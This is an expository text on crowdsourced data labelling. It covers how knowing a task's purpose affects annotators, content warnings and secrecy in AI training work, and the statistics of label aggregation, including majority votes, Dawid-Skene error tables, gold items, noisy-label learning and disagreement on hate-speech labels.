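### Paid workers and volunteers

In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) varied both the pay and the motive for a task on Mechanical Turk. Workers produced better results when the task appeared to help others. Earlier research had found that higher pay made workers quicker to accept or finish tasks but did not improve their work. Rogstadius and colleagues also found that pay and the wish to help reinforced each other, whereas some psychologists and economists worry that pay "crowds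 out" goodwill, meaning that people care less about helping once they are doing it for money.

Researchers can study purpose without pay by studying volunteers. In *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, Lyons and Zhang (2019) ran a randomised trial on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify images for scientists. Zooniverse emailed each of 3,300 members one of three randomly assigned invitations. All three asked for help with 1,061 photographs of grazing land in northern Kenya. Volunteers answered six questions about each photograph, such as whether it showed trees, shrubs or animals.

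One of the three invitations added that contributions would help advance crowd science and machine-learning algorithms, another emphasised the labour the project needed, and the third added nothing. The project pages differed in the same way.

Telling volunteers the purpose of the labels made them more accurate but less productive. They answered every question correctly for 49% of the images, compared with 35% for volunteers whose invitation had no added message (p = 0.03). This measure makes the improvement look large because one wrong answer makes the whole image count as incorrect. If mistakes on the six questions were independent, accuracy per question would be about 89% and 84%, respectively.

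Volunteers spent about the same total time on the project whichever invitation they received. Those who knew the purpose classified significantly fewer images, but the number of accurate classifications per person did not differ significantly between the groups. Knowing the purpose therefore seems to have made volunteers slower and more careful, without increasing the time they gave. In the cell experiment, paid workers who knew the purpose labelled more images than those who didn't, with about the same precision, possibly because they were paid for each extra image, while volunteers had no such reason to hurry.

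Only 197 people took part in the trial. Lyons and Zhang could not see who had opened the page and left, so they can't say whether the messages made people more careful or attracted more careful people. Anyone on Zooniverse already knows that the work is for science, so the trial compared a general purpose with a more specific one. Its results may not apply to paid workers who are told nothing about the purpose of their work.

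### Workers who forget the purpose

In *Significance of Task Significance in Online Marketplaces for Work*, Ren and Curley (2022) told people what a task was for and who would benefit, in one laboratory experiment and one on a live platform. This information improved the quality of the work only among those who could recall it, and most could not. Presenting it in a richer media format didn't help them remember it. Paying 50% more had no effect on quality.

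This result is weaker evidence for purpose statements than it seems. The researchers could randomize who saw the purpose, but not who remembered it. People who remember one sentence of the instructions have probably read the rest carefully too, and careful readers may do better work whatever the task is for. Ren and Curley also found that English ability and personality affected recall. A fairer test would show some workers an unrelated sentence in place of the purpose, then compare those who remembered that sentence with those who remembered the purpose.

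In the cell experiment, workers heard words such as "tumor" and "cells" 16 times before labelling their first image, and they saw reminders of the purpose in eight places on the labelling page. A requester who mentions the purpose once, in the kind of paragraph that most workers missed in Rothwell's geography quizzes, should not expect the same effect.

### Using the purpose to decide what to write

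Knowing the purpose of the labels can also help workers who are already trying hard, by showing them what matters. Simons, Gurari and Fleischmann (2020), in *I Hope This Is Helpful*, studied a task in which 1,623 Mechanical Turk workers described 39,213 photographs that blind people had taken with a phone app, with five captions per photograph. The task began by telling workers that the captions would help build systems that describe the world to blind people. It then asked them to include whatever might be important to a blind person, as if describing the image to a friend on the phone.

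Knowing what the labels are for helps workers choose between details that are equally correct. For example, a blind person who photographs a tin probably wants to know what is in it, so a worker can put the word "tomatoes" before the pattern of the tablecloth.

But workers still had many questions. About a third of them left comments, and Simons and colleagues sorted these 1,064 comments by theme. Twelve comments asked about colours. Others asked whether to include the nutrition information on a label or the direction of the light. Two asked whether the users were completely blind or had some sight, and 16 asked for more context, such as what the photographs were for. The most common suggestion, in 104 comments, was to show examples of a good caption.

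"Important to a person who is blind" is a standard, and like the wheelchair standard that Laux and colleagues tested, it leaves workers to decide what meets it. Here, workers often had to decide without knowing what the photographer wanted to find out. The app let people attach a question to a photograph, and showing workers the question would have helped them choose which details to include. But they would then have answered the question instead of writing a general description, so a requester who wants general captions would do better to list the details that blind users usually need.

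There is no sign that knowing the purpose made workers agree more. Captions of the same photograph were about as similar as those in the most popular captioning dataset, which used the same basic task design. This is weak evidence because blind people's photographs are often blurred or badly framed, which makes them harder to describe consistently. Simons and colleagues also had no comparison group that described the same photographs without knowing the purpose.

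The purpose motivated some workers. In 16 comments, workers welcomed the chance to help blind people, and several workers mentioned a blind relative or their own failing sight. One worker was unsure of meeting the requirements and feared a rejection, but accepted the task because they loved the project. In another 55 comments, workers hoped their caption was useful or was what the researchers wanted. Some of these workers evidently cared about doing the job well but couldn't tell whether they had.

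### Training an AI to be fair

Knowing the purpose helped workers in the caption task choose among true descriptions, but when a task asks for a judgment, it can change the judgment itself. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. People often reject offers of less than 30% of the sum, even though accepting any offer above zero would earn them more money.

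Participants recruited on Prolific responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The game told them that half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The software picked one round at random and paid the participant 5% of what they had earned in it. Before the game, the researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session with larger bonuses. The other 103 participants were told nothing about training.

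Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, defined as $3 or less, than those who did not. The two groups treated fair offers about the same. The extra rejections might have been self-interested, since an AI that learned to make fair offers would pay the participants more in the later session.

A second experiment, with more than 300 people, added a group who believed that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more of these offers than people who didn't know about any AI training. So participants were willing to give up money even when a fairer AI would benefit only strangers.

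Rejecting a $3 offer cost a participant just 0.6 cents or so on average, because they lost 15 cents only if the software picked that round, a one-in-24 chance. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if more money were at stake.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from knowing the purpose. In every round, participants in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a message that the offer was training an AI. The others saw neither. People may act more fairly just because they feel watched. To separate the two effects, the researchers could show everyone the webcam and tell only some of them that the recordings would train an AI.

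*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same general result. When participants later played again, knowing that nobody would use their choices for training, those who had trained an AI still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Removing a purpose statement halfway through a project may therefore not undo its effect on workers who have already read it.

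According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the researchers had not asked participants why they behaved that way. Kool said people might not have been thinking about the AI's future at all, and the experiment might just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

The follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), tested this by reversing the incentive. This time the AI would learn to respond to offers, and participants or other people would make offers to it in a later session. The profitable strategy was to accept low offers, which earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as evidence that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation, though some participants may not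 have worked out the profitable strategy.

Whether the change in behaviour is a problem depends on what the requester wants the AI to learn. Choices that people make without thinking about AI are better data for predicting how they will treat a real offer, but an AI that should act fairly may be better trained on choices that people make as teachers. If a requester mixes the two kinds without recording which workers knew the purpose, both will be hard to interpret.

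### Describing a dog and judging a dog

Requesters often collect labels for one purpose and later use them for another. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, studied what happens when labels collected to describe something are later used to decide whether it breaks a rule. They collected labels for four datasets, each matched to an invented policy, such as a dress code or an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs.

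One group of labellers answered factual questions about each item, such as whether the dog in a photograph looked aggressive. The researchers used these answers to work out whether the item broke a policy that the labellers did not know about. Another group read the policy and judged directly whether each item broke it. The factual answers implied more violations in all four datasets. Zewe's MIT News article *AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* reports that the average difference ranged from 8% for the dress code to 20% for the dogs.

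Someone describing a photograph of a dog baring its teeth over a toy may well tick "looks aggressive", but someone deciding whether the dog may live in the building might notice the toy and let the dog stay. Balagopalan's team suggests that people are generally more lenient when they judge rule violations than when they describe what they see, though it did not test why.

Models trained on the factual labels also wrongly predicted violations more often than models trained on direct judgments, and did worst on items that people disagreed about. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the type of label could affect a model's performance more than factors developers often worry about, such as dataset size.

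Ghassemi, the senior researcher on the study, told Zewe that people would label features differently if they knew somebody would use them for a judgment. That may be true, but this experiment doesn't quite show it, because the two groups answered different questions and only one had read the policy. A person judging a violation can weigh a doubtful feature against the rest of the picture, while a person describing it has to say yes or no to each feature. To isolate the effect of purpose, the researchers would need another group that answered the factual questions knowing their answers would decide which dogs could stay.

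A requester should ask workers the question that the finished system will have to answer. If a bus company wants to know which messages need action within the hour, it should ask workers that, rather than asking whether each message mentions a fault and then treating every fault as urgent.

### Reasons for silence

These experiments support a common reason for hiding the labels' purpose from workers, which is that knowing it could prime them. A worker who knows the labels will train a hate-speech filter may look harder for hate and find it in messages that would not otherwise have bothered them. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Participants in the ultimatum game became stricter when they thought they were training an AI, while people who knew about the dog policy were more lenient than those who only described the dogs.

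Priming matters most when the requester wants to know how people react without guidance, and much less when knowing the purpose helps workers find a correct answer. For example, captions are of little use to blind people if the workers writing them don't know who will use them.

For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people from universities and companies who design tasks with distressing content, such as labelling violent material or playing a harmful user to test a chatbot's defences. The designers had no shared standard for warning workers. They relied on their own sense of what counts as harmful, and often learned of harm only indirectly, after workers had finished. Many saw a trade-off between disclosing the risks and getting good data.

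Qian and colleagues illustrate the harm to workers with a composite story based on documented cases. A worker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages to a suicide crisis line, some of them graphic. The task triggers symptoms of the worker's post-traumatic stress disorder and disturbs their sleep for days. The worker writes to the requester that they would never have accepted the task if they had known. The requester wants to build AI for mental health support, but the task's title indicates neither this purpose nor the kind of material involved.

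Workers on the caption task made milder versions of this complaint in their comments. One objected to photographs of insects, another pointed out an unpleasant foot parasite, and some suggested warning people about adult content.

The risk of priming workers is a weaker reason to hide a task's content than to hide its purpose. "Some of these messages describe self-harm" warns workers about what they will see, but doesn't suggest which emotion to choose for any message. The warning could still change the labels by changing who takes part, because people who have been through a crisis may be more likely to leave and may also be the best at recognising one. But withholding the warning denies these people the chance to refuse. Prolific has a tool for such warnings and asks requesters whether a study contains disturbing material, but platforms share no common practice.

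Labeling work doesn't always get outside ethical review. University researchers usually need approval from an ethics board before they study people, but companies can have annotators label harmful material without that approval unless they plan to publish the work as research. Qian and colleagues also note that the industry's secrecy makes it hard to find out how companies apply their own ethical principles to this work.

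### Working for "the client"

In the newer work for AI developers, workers often are not told the purpose of their labels because it is confidential. *You Could Be Next* (2026), published by The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on Josh Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote chatbot prompts, ideal answers, and detailed checklists of what made each answer ideal. Managers did not tell her whose AI she was training or what the project was for, and they referred to the developer only as "the client".

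Dzieza describes this secrecy as standard practice. Projects have codenames, and workers who discover the client's identity may not tell anyone, even colleagues. One Mercor agreement allows workers to describe their work only in very general terms. Some workers are so afraid of breaking the rules that they invent codenames for the codenames when they discuss projects online. However, a graphic designer on another Mercor project knew that she was tagging Instagram videos for Meta.

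Developers are understandably secretive, because the kind of data a company buys can reveal what its next model will do, and a project with thousands of workers would otherwise leak quickly. But they can withhold the client's name and still tell workers what the labels are for.

Another worker, Ernest, slowed recordings of conversations to a tenth of their normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped speaking. In many of the clips, somebody was talking to a chatbot and occasionally said "huh" or "I see". Ernest assumed the project was meant to make AI better at natural conversation, but he didn't know. The purpose could affect the labels. If a voice assistant will use the timings to learn when to stop talking, "I see" should probably not count as an interruption. If the timings are for transcripts, it should be marked like any other speech. A manager could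 explain the purpose in one sentence without naming the company.

Knowing the purpose matters more when the instructions don't cover a case, because it is hard to choose the more useful of two answers without knowing who will use them. A television producer told Dzieza that when he asked for guidance on a Mercor project, he was sent a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the caption "Use your judgment". He added that people who judged wrongly lost their jobs.

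Workers who aren't told what their labels are for can still enjoy the work. One worker, Katya, enjoyed her first project, which paid well and let her play with the models, and said it was "like having a real job". Interesting work and good pay may make up for not knowing the purpose, at least for a while.

Knowing what the labels are for troubles some of these workers. Many had lost work to AI and were now training it to do their old jobs. A documentary maker told a colleague that it was like "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave". The experiments on motivation mostly used purposes that almost anyone would support, such as cancer research, so they provide little evidence about how hard people work for a purpose they dislike.

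The volunteer trial came close to testing this, apparently by accident. The invitation that emphasised labour told volunteers their contributions would help the researchers "replace the hiring of university student research assistants". People who received it classified fewer than half as many images as people whose invitation had no added message. Their accuracy was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (45% compared with 35%, p = 0.155). Lyons and Zhang attribute the lower output to a better match between the volunteers and the work. Some volunteers may also have disliked the idea of taking a job away from a student.

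## How misread instructions turn into label errors

Careless workers and workers who misread the instructions can make the same number of mistakes, but carelessness tends to produce random label errors, while misread instructions can produce systematic ones. Random errors differ from one annotator to the next because people slip on different messages, so having a second annotator label the same message usually exposes them. Systematic errors, such as marking every angry message "Urgent", are harder to catch this way because many annotators share them and the second annotator is likely to make the same mistake.

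Harvey and colleagues also distinguish "error", when an annotator doesn't follow the instructions, from "ambiguity", when the instructions don't contain enough information to settle the label. Their paper cites research in which annotation managers treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, which wouldn't clarify an ambiguous task.

### What a majority vote can repair

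Suppose an odd number of annotators, $n$, label an item independently, and each is right with probability $p$. The probability that the majority is right is:

$$q = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ annotators are right, and the sum covers every case in which they are the majority. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, used this formula to work out when extra labels help. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time. At 90%, the vote is right 97% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. At 50%, extra votes don't change the accuracy, and below 50% they lower it.

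The formula uses one value of $p$ for all items, but $p$ varies across items when an instruction is ambiguous. In a hypothetical job, the instruction is clear for 85% of the items, and annotators label those correctly 90% of the time. On the other 15%, the wording suggests the wrong label, and annotators are right only 30% of the time. A majority vote among three annotators raises accuracy on the clear items to 97.2% but lowers it on the ambiguous ones to 21.6%, so overall accuracy is 0.85 × 97.2% + 0.15 × 21.6%, or 85.9%.

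The table compares this job with one in which tired workers are right 81% of the time on every item.

| Annotators per item | Tired workers | Ambiguous instruction, all items | Ambiguous instruction, ambiguous items only | Instruction repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 85.9% | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 86.7% | 16.3% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 98.4% | 86.4% | 9.9% | 99.9% |
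| 21 | 99.9% | 85.4% | 2.6% | Over 99.9% |

With one annotator per item, tired workers and workers confused by an ambiguous instruction are equally accurate. Extra votes remove nearly all of the tired workers' mistakes. With the ambiguous instruction, however, accuracy peaks at 86.7% and then falls towards 85% as votes are added, because a large crowd gets almost every clear item right and almost every ambiguous item wrong. With five votes per item, the ambiguous items cause about 95% of the remaining errors. Three annotators with a clarified instruction are more accurate than any number with the original.

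These are averages, and a single batch can differ a lot from them. If the same three people label the whole batch and each sticks to one reading of the instruction, accuracy depends on which reading most of them have. It would be about 98% if most have the right one, which would happen roughly one time in five, and about 83% otherwise.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) recommends collecting several labels per item to deal with mistakes, and planning carefully and running pilots to deal with ambiguous guidelines.

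Low effort doesn't always produce random errors, though. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed described annotators who judged a text's sentiment from keywords instead of reading it carefully. If most of the bus company's workers skim for capitals and exclamation marks, they will make the same mistakes as people who think "urgent" means angry. Voting can't correct those mistakes, because most workers give the same wrong label. But if workers misread a vague instruction in many different ways, their errors may scatter enough for voting to help.

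### Majorities that were wrong

This happens with real workers. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, had Mechanical Turk workers answer questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?", with nine workers per image. The instructions included examples, though not necessarily of the hardest cases. Accuracy was 98.6% on clear images and 41.7% on ambiguous ones in one version of the task, and 86.8% and 42.2% in another task. The paper calls these figures individual accuracy in one place and majority-vote accuracy in another, but reports that the majority was wrong on the ambiguous images in both tasks.

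Robot dogs were among the worst cases. The requester didn't want them counted as dogs, and workers labelled only 26% of the images correctly, though that percentage probably rests on just three images. In the four other tasks, accuracy on ambiguous images was between 72% and 94%, high enough for voting to help. Voting therefore fails on ambiguous images only when most people's intuition differs from what the requester wants. The researchers chose the ambiguous images deliberately, so the study doesn't show how common such items are in ordinary work.

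The majority can be wrong in larger crowds too. Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015), in *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, examined Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify pictures of galaxies. The majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference answer for 23% of the objects. Kamar and colleagues compare such errors to optical illusions. The cause may be how the pictures look, in which case better-worded instructions might not help, but the majority vote failed for the same reason as in the dog tasks.

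*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) statistically divides each mistake into a part due to the item, a part due to the annotator's stable habits, and a part due to passing circumstances such as fatigue. An ambiguous instruction would mostly increase the first part, because it causes errors only on items whose correct label it leaves unclear.

Chew and colleagues tested the approach on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. For a typical annotator, the chance of error rose from about 6% to 35%. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from patterns in the same annotations. They also counted a label as wrong when it differed from the annotators'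 consensus, so a mistake that all four shared would count as correct.

### High agreement on the wrong answer

With two possible labels, two independent annotators who are each right with probability $p$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Suppose that 95% of annotators share a misreading that reverses the correct binary label. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, but their accuracy is 5%. If each label is equally common, even Cohen's kappa is 0.81. Annotators who are right 95% of the time would have the same agreement and kappa, because swapping 0.95 and 0.05 leaves the formula unchanged, so no agreement score can distinguish the two groups.

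A misreading rarely reverses every label. Workers who think "urgent" means "angry" still label calm complaints about ticket prices correctly. But the arithmetic applies to the items the misreading affects, and the workers' agreement on those items makes the wrong labels look reliable.

Asking the same annotator to label an item again later can help separate slips from stable readings of the instruction. Someone who clicked the wrong button will probably correct it, while someone who misunderstood the instruction will probably give the same answer. This check can't show whether a stable reading is correct, however. Few teams use it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported such a check.

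### Weighting workers by their past answers

A majority vote counts everyone equally, which wastes information when some workers are much better than others. Sheng and colleagues calculated that a majority vote among three workers with accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90% is only 80% accurate. The requester would get better labels from the best worker alone, but needs a way to identify that worker.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing any correct answers. They developed the method for patient records, where doctors may record different answers for the same patient. In labelling, it usually works like this:

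1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate an error table for each worker. The table gives the chance that the worker chooses each label when the true label is "Urgent", and when it is "Not urgent". Also estimate how common each true label is.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

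*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) notes that this procedure finds the best answer near its starting point, which may not be the best overall.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the chance that worker $j$ gives the answer they gave, $y_j$, when the true label is $k$, then:

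$$P(\text{true label is } k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that carries over to the bus company. Suppose 20% of messages are urgent, and three workers have these error tables:

| Worker | Chooses "Urgent" for urgent messages | Chooses "Urgent" for other messages | Answer for this message |
|---|---|---|---|
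| A | 75% | 40% | Urgent |
| B | 65% | 30% | Urgent |
| C | 90% | 20% | Not urgent |

The score for "Urgent" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The score for "Not urgent" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the message is urgent is therefore only 11%, even though two of the three workers chose that label. A and B often raise false alarms, and C rarely misses an emergency.

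The method handles some kinds of low effort well. If a worker chooses "Urgent" 90% of the time regardless of the message, their answer multiplies both scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect the result. A worker with a consistent bias can still be useful, because the error table corrects for it.

Methods that use error tables do not always beat majority voting, and *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that their average accuracy across datasets was lower. According to the paper, requesters in practice often screen their workers and collect at least five labels per item, and voting is very competitive under those conditions.

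### Why the method misses a shared misreading

Of the bus company's 100 messages, 30 are angry and ten report a live emergency, with four in both groups. If nearly all the workers mark the angry messages as urgent, the first guess at the true labels is that those 30 are the urgent ones. Almost every worker then has a nearly perfect error table when judged against that guess, so the next round produces the same labels and the estimates settle there.

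If another worker understands the instruction and marks the ten real emergencies, those marks will include four of the 30 messages the crowd labeled urgent (13%) and six of the other 70 (9%). Those rates are so close that the worker seems to be answering almost at random, so the method gives very little weight to the only person who is right.

More careful calculation can't solve this, because the labels would look the same whether most workers are right about what is urgent or most are labelling something else. The method in effect assumes that most are right. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that if too many annotators are adversarial, giving wrong answers on purpose, the model cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones. A shared misreading has the same effect, even though the workers don't intend to mislead anyone.

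The method assumes that workers' mistakes are independent of each other once the true label is fixed. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that a strict version of this assumption requires errors to come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to the content. Recent research, including *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), still starts from independence.

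### Adding the difficulty of the item

Some models allow for the fact that certain items are harder than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, estimate the label, each worker's skill and each image's difficulty together. For a choice between two labels, their model is:

$$P(\text{worker is right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the worker's skill and $\beta$, which is always positive, is how easy the image is. The model beat majority voting on both simulated and real data. When workers disagree about a blurred photograph, the model can attribute the disagreement to the photograph instead of lowering its estimates of their skill.

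As an item gets harder, $\beta$ approaches zero and a skilled worker's chance of being right falls towards 50%, but never below it. The model therefore represents difficulty as uncertainty. It can't represent an item that leads 70% of good workers to the same wrong answer, and will tend to treat that answer as right. Kamar and colleagues add that difficulty can help predict whether a worker will make a mistake, but not which mistake.

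Later models are more flexible. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also estimates how easy an item is to guess and how well it distinguishes good annotators from poor ones. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (Chu, Ma and Wang) separates errors that annotators share from those particular to one person.

Besides the volunteers' labels, Kamar and colleagues gave their models correct answers for some of the galaxies and 52 features that software had measured in each picture. The models could then learn which kinds of picture misled volunteers and correct the labels of similar pictures. They were more accurate than models without the picture features, as long as they had some correct answers to learn from.

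Language models with similar training data or prompts also tend to make similar labelling mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators, two of them closely related. In this example, a method that treats the annotators' errors as independent picks the wrong label, even when given each annotator's true accuracy.

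Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that such methods can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when annotators share a lasting bias. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of correct labels and are assumed to approve 30% of wrong ones. Each approval then appears to triple the odds that a label is correct, so five approvals turn even odds into 243 to 1. But if a shared bias leads the reviewers to approve 90% of wrong labels too, the actual odds are still even after five approvals.

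Yang and colleagues' system allows for both explanations and can request a fresh label instead of another review. In conditions where shared bias made reviews unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of checking and mistakes by an average of 4.65% compared with a system that tracked correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and their proof that the system makes the best choices assumes that reviewers' behavior with and without the bias is already known.

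### What gold items can and cannot reveal

Gold items provide the outside evidence that votes lack, but only if they include the cases that workers misread. Two of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed that unrepresentative gold labels will systematically miss problems. If the bus company tests workers with only a report of a door that opens while the bus is moving fast and a thank-you note to a driver, everyone who thinks "urgent" means angry may pass.

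Choosing the gold messages at random would not reliably catch the worker who marks the angry messages. That worker is right on 68 of the 100 messages, and the company allows three mistakes on ten gold messages, so the worker would pass about 60% of the time.

The company would learn more by looking at which gold messages workers miss, because a total score for each worker hides any pattern in the errors. Careless workers should make scattered mistakes, while workers who share a misreading should miss the same messages, in this case the angry complaints and the calmly worded emergencies. When most workers fail the same gold item, the requester should suspect the instruction or the answer key before suspecting the workers.

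Gold items measure agreement with the requester, so they can't show whether the requester's reading of the instructions is right. If the answer key is wrong, as Laux and colleagues' key may have been about some ramps without handrails, screening with gold items removes the workers who were right and leaves those who agree with the key and with each other.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

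A model that learns from many similar items acts rather like a majority vote across them. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of correct labels for a certain kind of message would be "Urgent", and that random mistakes flip every label with probability $r$. The share of "Urgent" labels in the training data is then:

$$\tilde{h} = r + (1-2r)h$$

If $r$ is below one half, this share is above 50% exactly when $h$ is. The boundary between "Urgent" and "Not urgent" therefore stays in the same place, but the difference between the two sides shrinks by a factor of $1-2r$. Detecting that difference takes roughly $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as much data, which is about 1.6 times if 10% of labels are wrong, six times if 30% are and 25 times if 40% are.

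Sheng and colleagues showed the pattern by deliberately flipping labels in a mushroom dataset and training a simple decision tree on it. The tree soon classified every mushroom correctly when the labels were perfect, but it learned more slowly as the labels got noisier. When half of the labels were wrong, adding more data did not help.

Random errors can still shift the boundary if they mostly go one way. Suppose that 40% of workers click "Not urgent" without reading and the rest are always right. If a share $h$ of similar items is truly urgent, the share labeled "Urgent" is $0.6h$, which exceeds one half only when $h$ is above 83%. A model trained on single labels would therefore miss borderline emergencies, even though the workers made their errors independently.

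Training can also tolerate mistakes that are more common on some items than others. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that if the chance of a flipped label depends on the item but not on its true label, a suitable learning method still approaches the best possible classifier as data grows. The result requires the correct label to remain more likely than the wrong one, which is no longer true when workers share a misreading.

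More data helps where noisy labels still favour the right answer, but makes the model more certain of a mistake where they favour the wrong one. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) concludes that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions. *Label Noise* (2024) finds that ignoring the noise is nearly the best strategy, and identifies conditions in which more data drives the extra error to zero. These results are compatible because the first paper considers the worst case, while the second measures how much of the correct signal survives at each item.

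The invented job with the ambiguous instruction shows both effects. If a model has unlimited examples with one label each and can recognise the ambiguous items, it averages out the slips on the clear items and gets them all right. On the ambiguous items, it learns the wrong answer that 70% of annotators gave and gets them all wrong. Its accuracy is 85%, better than the 81% of its training labels, but more data can't improve it further.

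The requester may not notice, because the test labels often come from the same workers and instructions. With one label per test item, the model that learned the misreading would score 87%, while a perfect model would score only 81%. Collecting five votes per test item would widen the gap, with scores of 97% and 87%.

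## Disagreement over contested categories

Majority votes, error tables and gold items are all based on the assumption that every item has a correct label. But people who understand the instructions and try hard may still disagree about categories such as hate speech, offensiveness or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. Rules taken from building codes helped workers judge building entrances, but there is no similar code for deciding what is offensive.

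Suppose the invented bus company also wants to label messages that are abusive to staff, and a passenger writes, "Tell the driver on the 42 to get her eyes tested, silly cow." One worker calls this abuse and another calls it ordinary grumbling. The company can write a rule that decides the case, or it can keep every worker's opinion. The better choice depends on how it will use the labels.

### When a definition doesn't help

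In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested whether a definition makes judgments of hate speech more consistent. They collected 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis, and two team members labelled each one. Although the team knew the published definitions, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.38.

The researchers then asked 56 internet users to judge 20 tweets each. Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6. Twenty-five participants, chosen at random, saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct at the start and above every tweet. The rule prohibited promoting violence against people, or directly attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability.

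| Answer | With the definition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet is hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Twitter should ban it | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness (1–6) | 3.49 | 3.42 |

The definition did not consistently improve agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.18 and 0.29 for all three questions in both groups. Klaus Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm.

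Only the difference in the share of tweets that people wanted to ban was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Ross and colleagues infer that participants partly aligned their opinions with the definition. A simpler explanation is that participants may have been applying Twitter's rule without changing their minds. The definition came from Twitter's list of banned conduct, so people shown the definition were answering almost the same question twice, and their two answers differed in only 18 of 500 cases.

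Twitter's rule also leaves readers to decide what it means to "directly attack" someone. The researchers cite "the refugees will live off our money", which is an unfair generalisation but may or may not be a direct attack. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement, but an improvement of that size would not have made the labels reliable. The team concluded that annotators need more detailed instructions with clear-cut criteria.

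### Applying one view or collecting many

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tried detailed criteria in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, but argue that requesters should first decide whether they want such criteria. Under prescriptive instructions, every annotator must apply the one view set out in the guidelines. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own views, as in an opinion survey.

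The researchers randomly divided 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK into three groups of 20. Every worker labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; disregard your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
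| Control | The same question as the prescriptive group | A short definition: the post is abusive and targets a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. It was low in the descriptive group, despite 74% agreement, because one label was much more common than the other.

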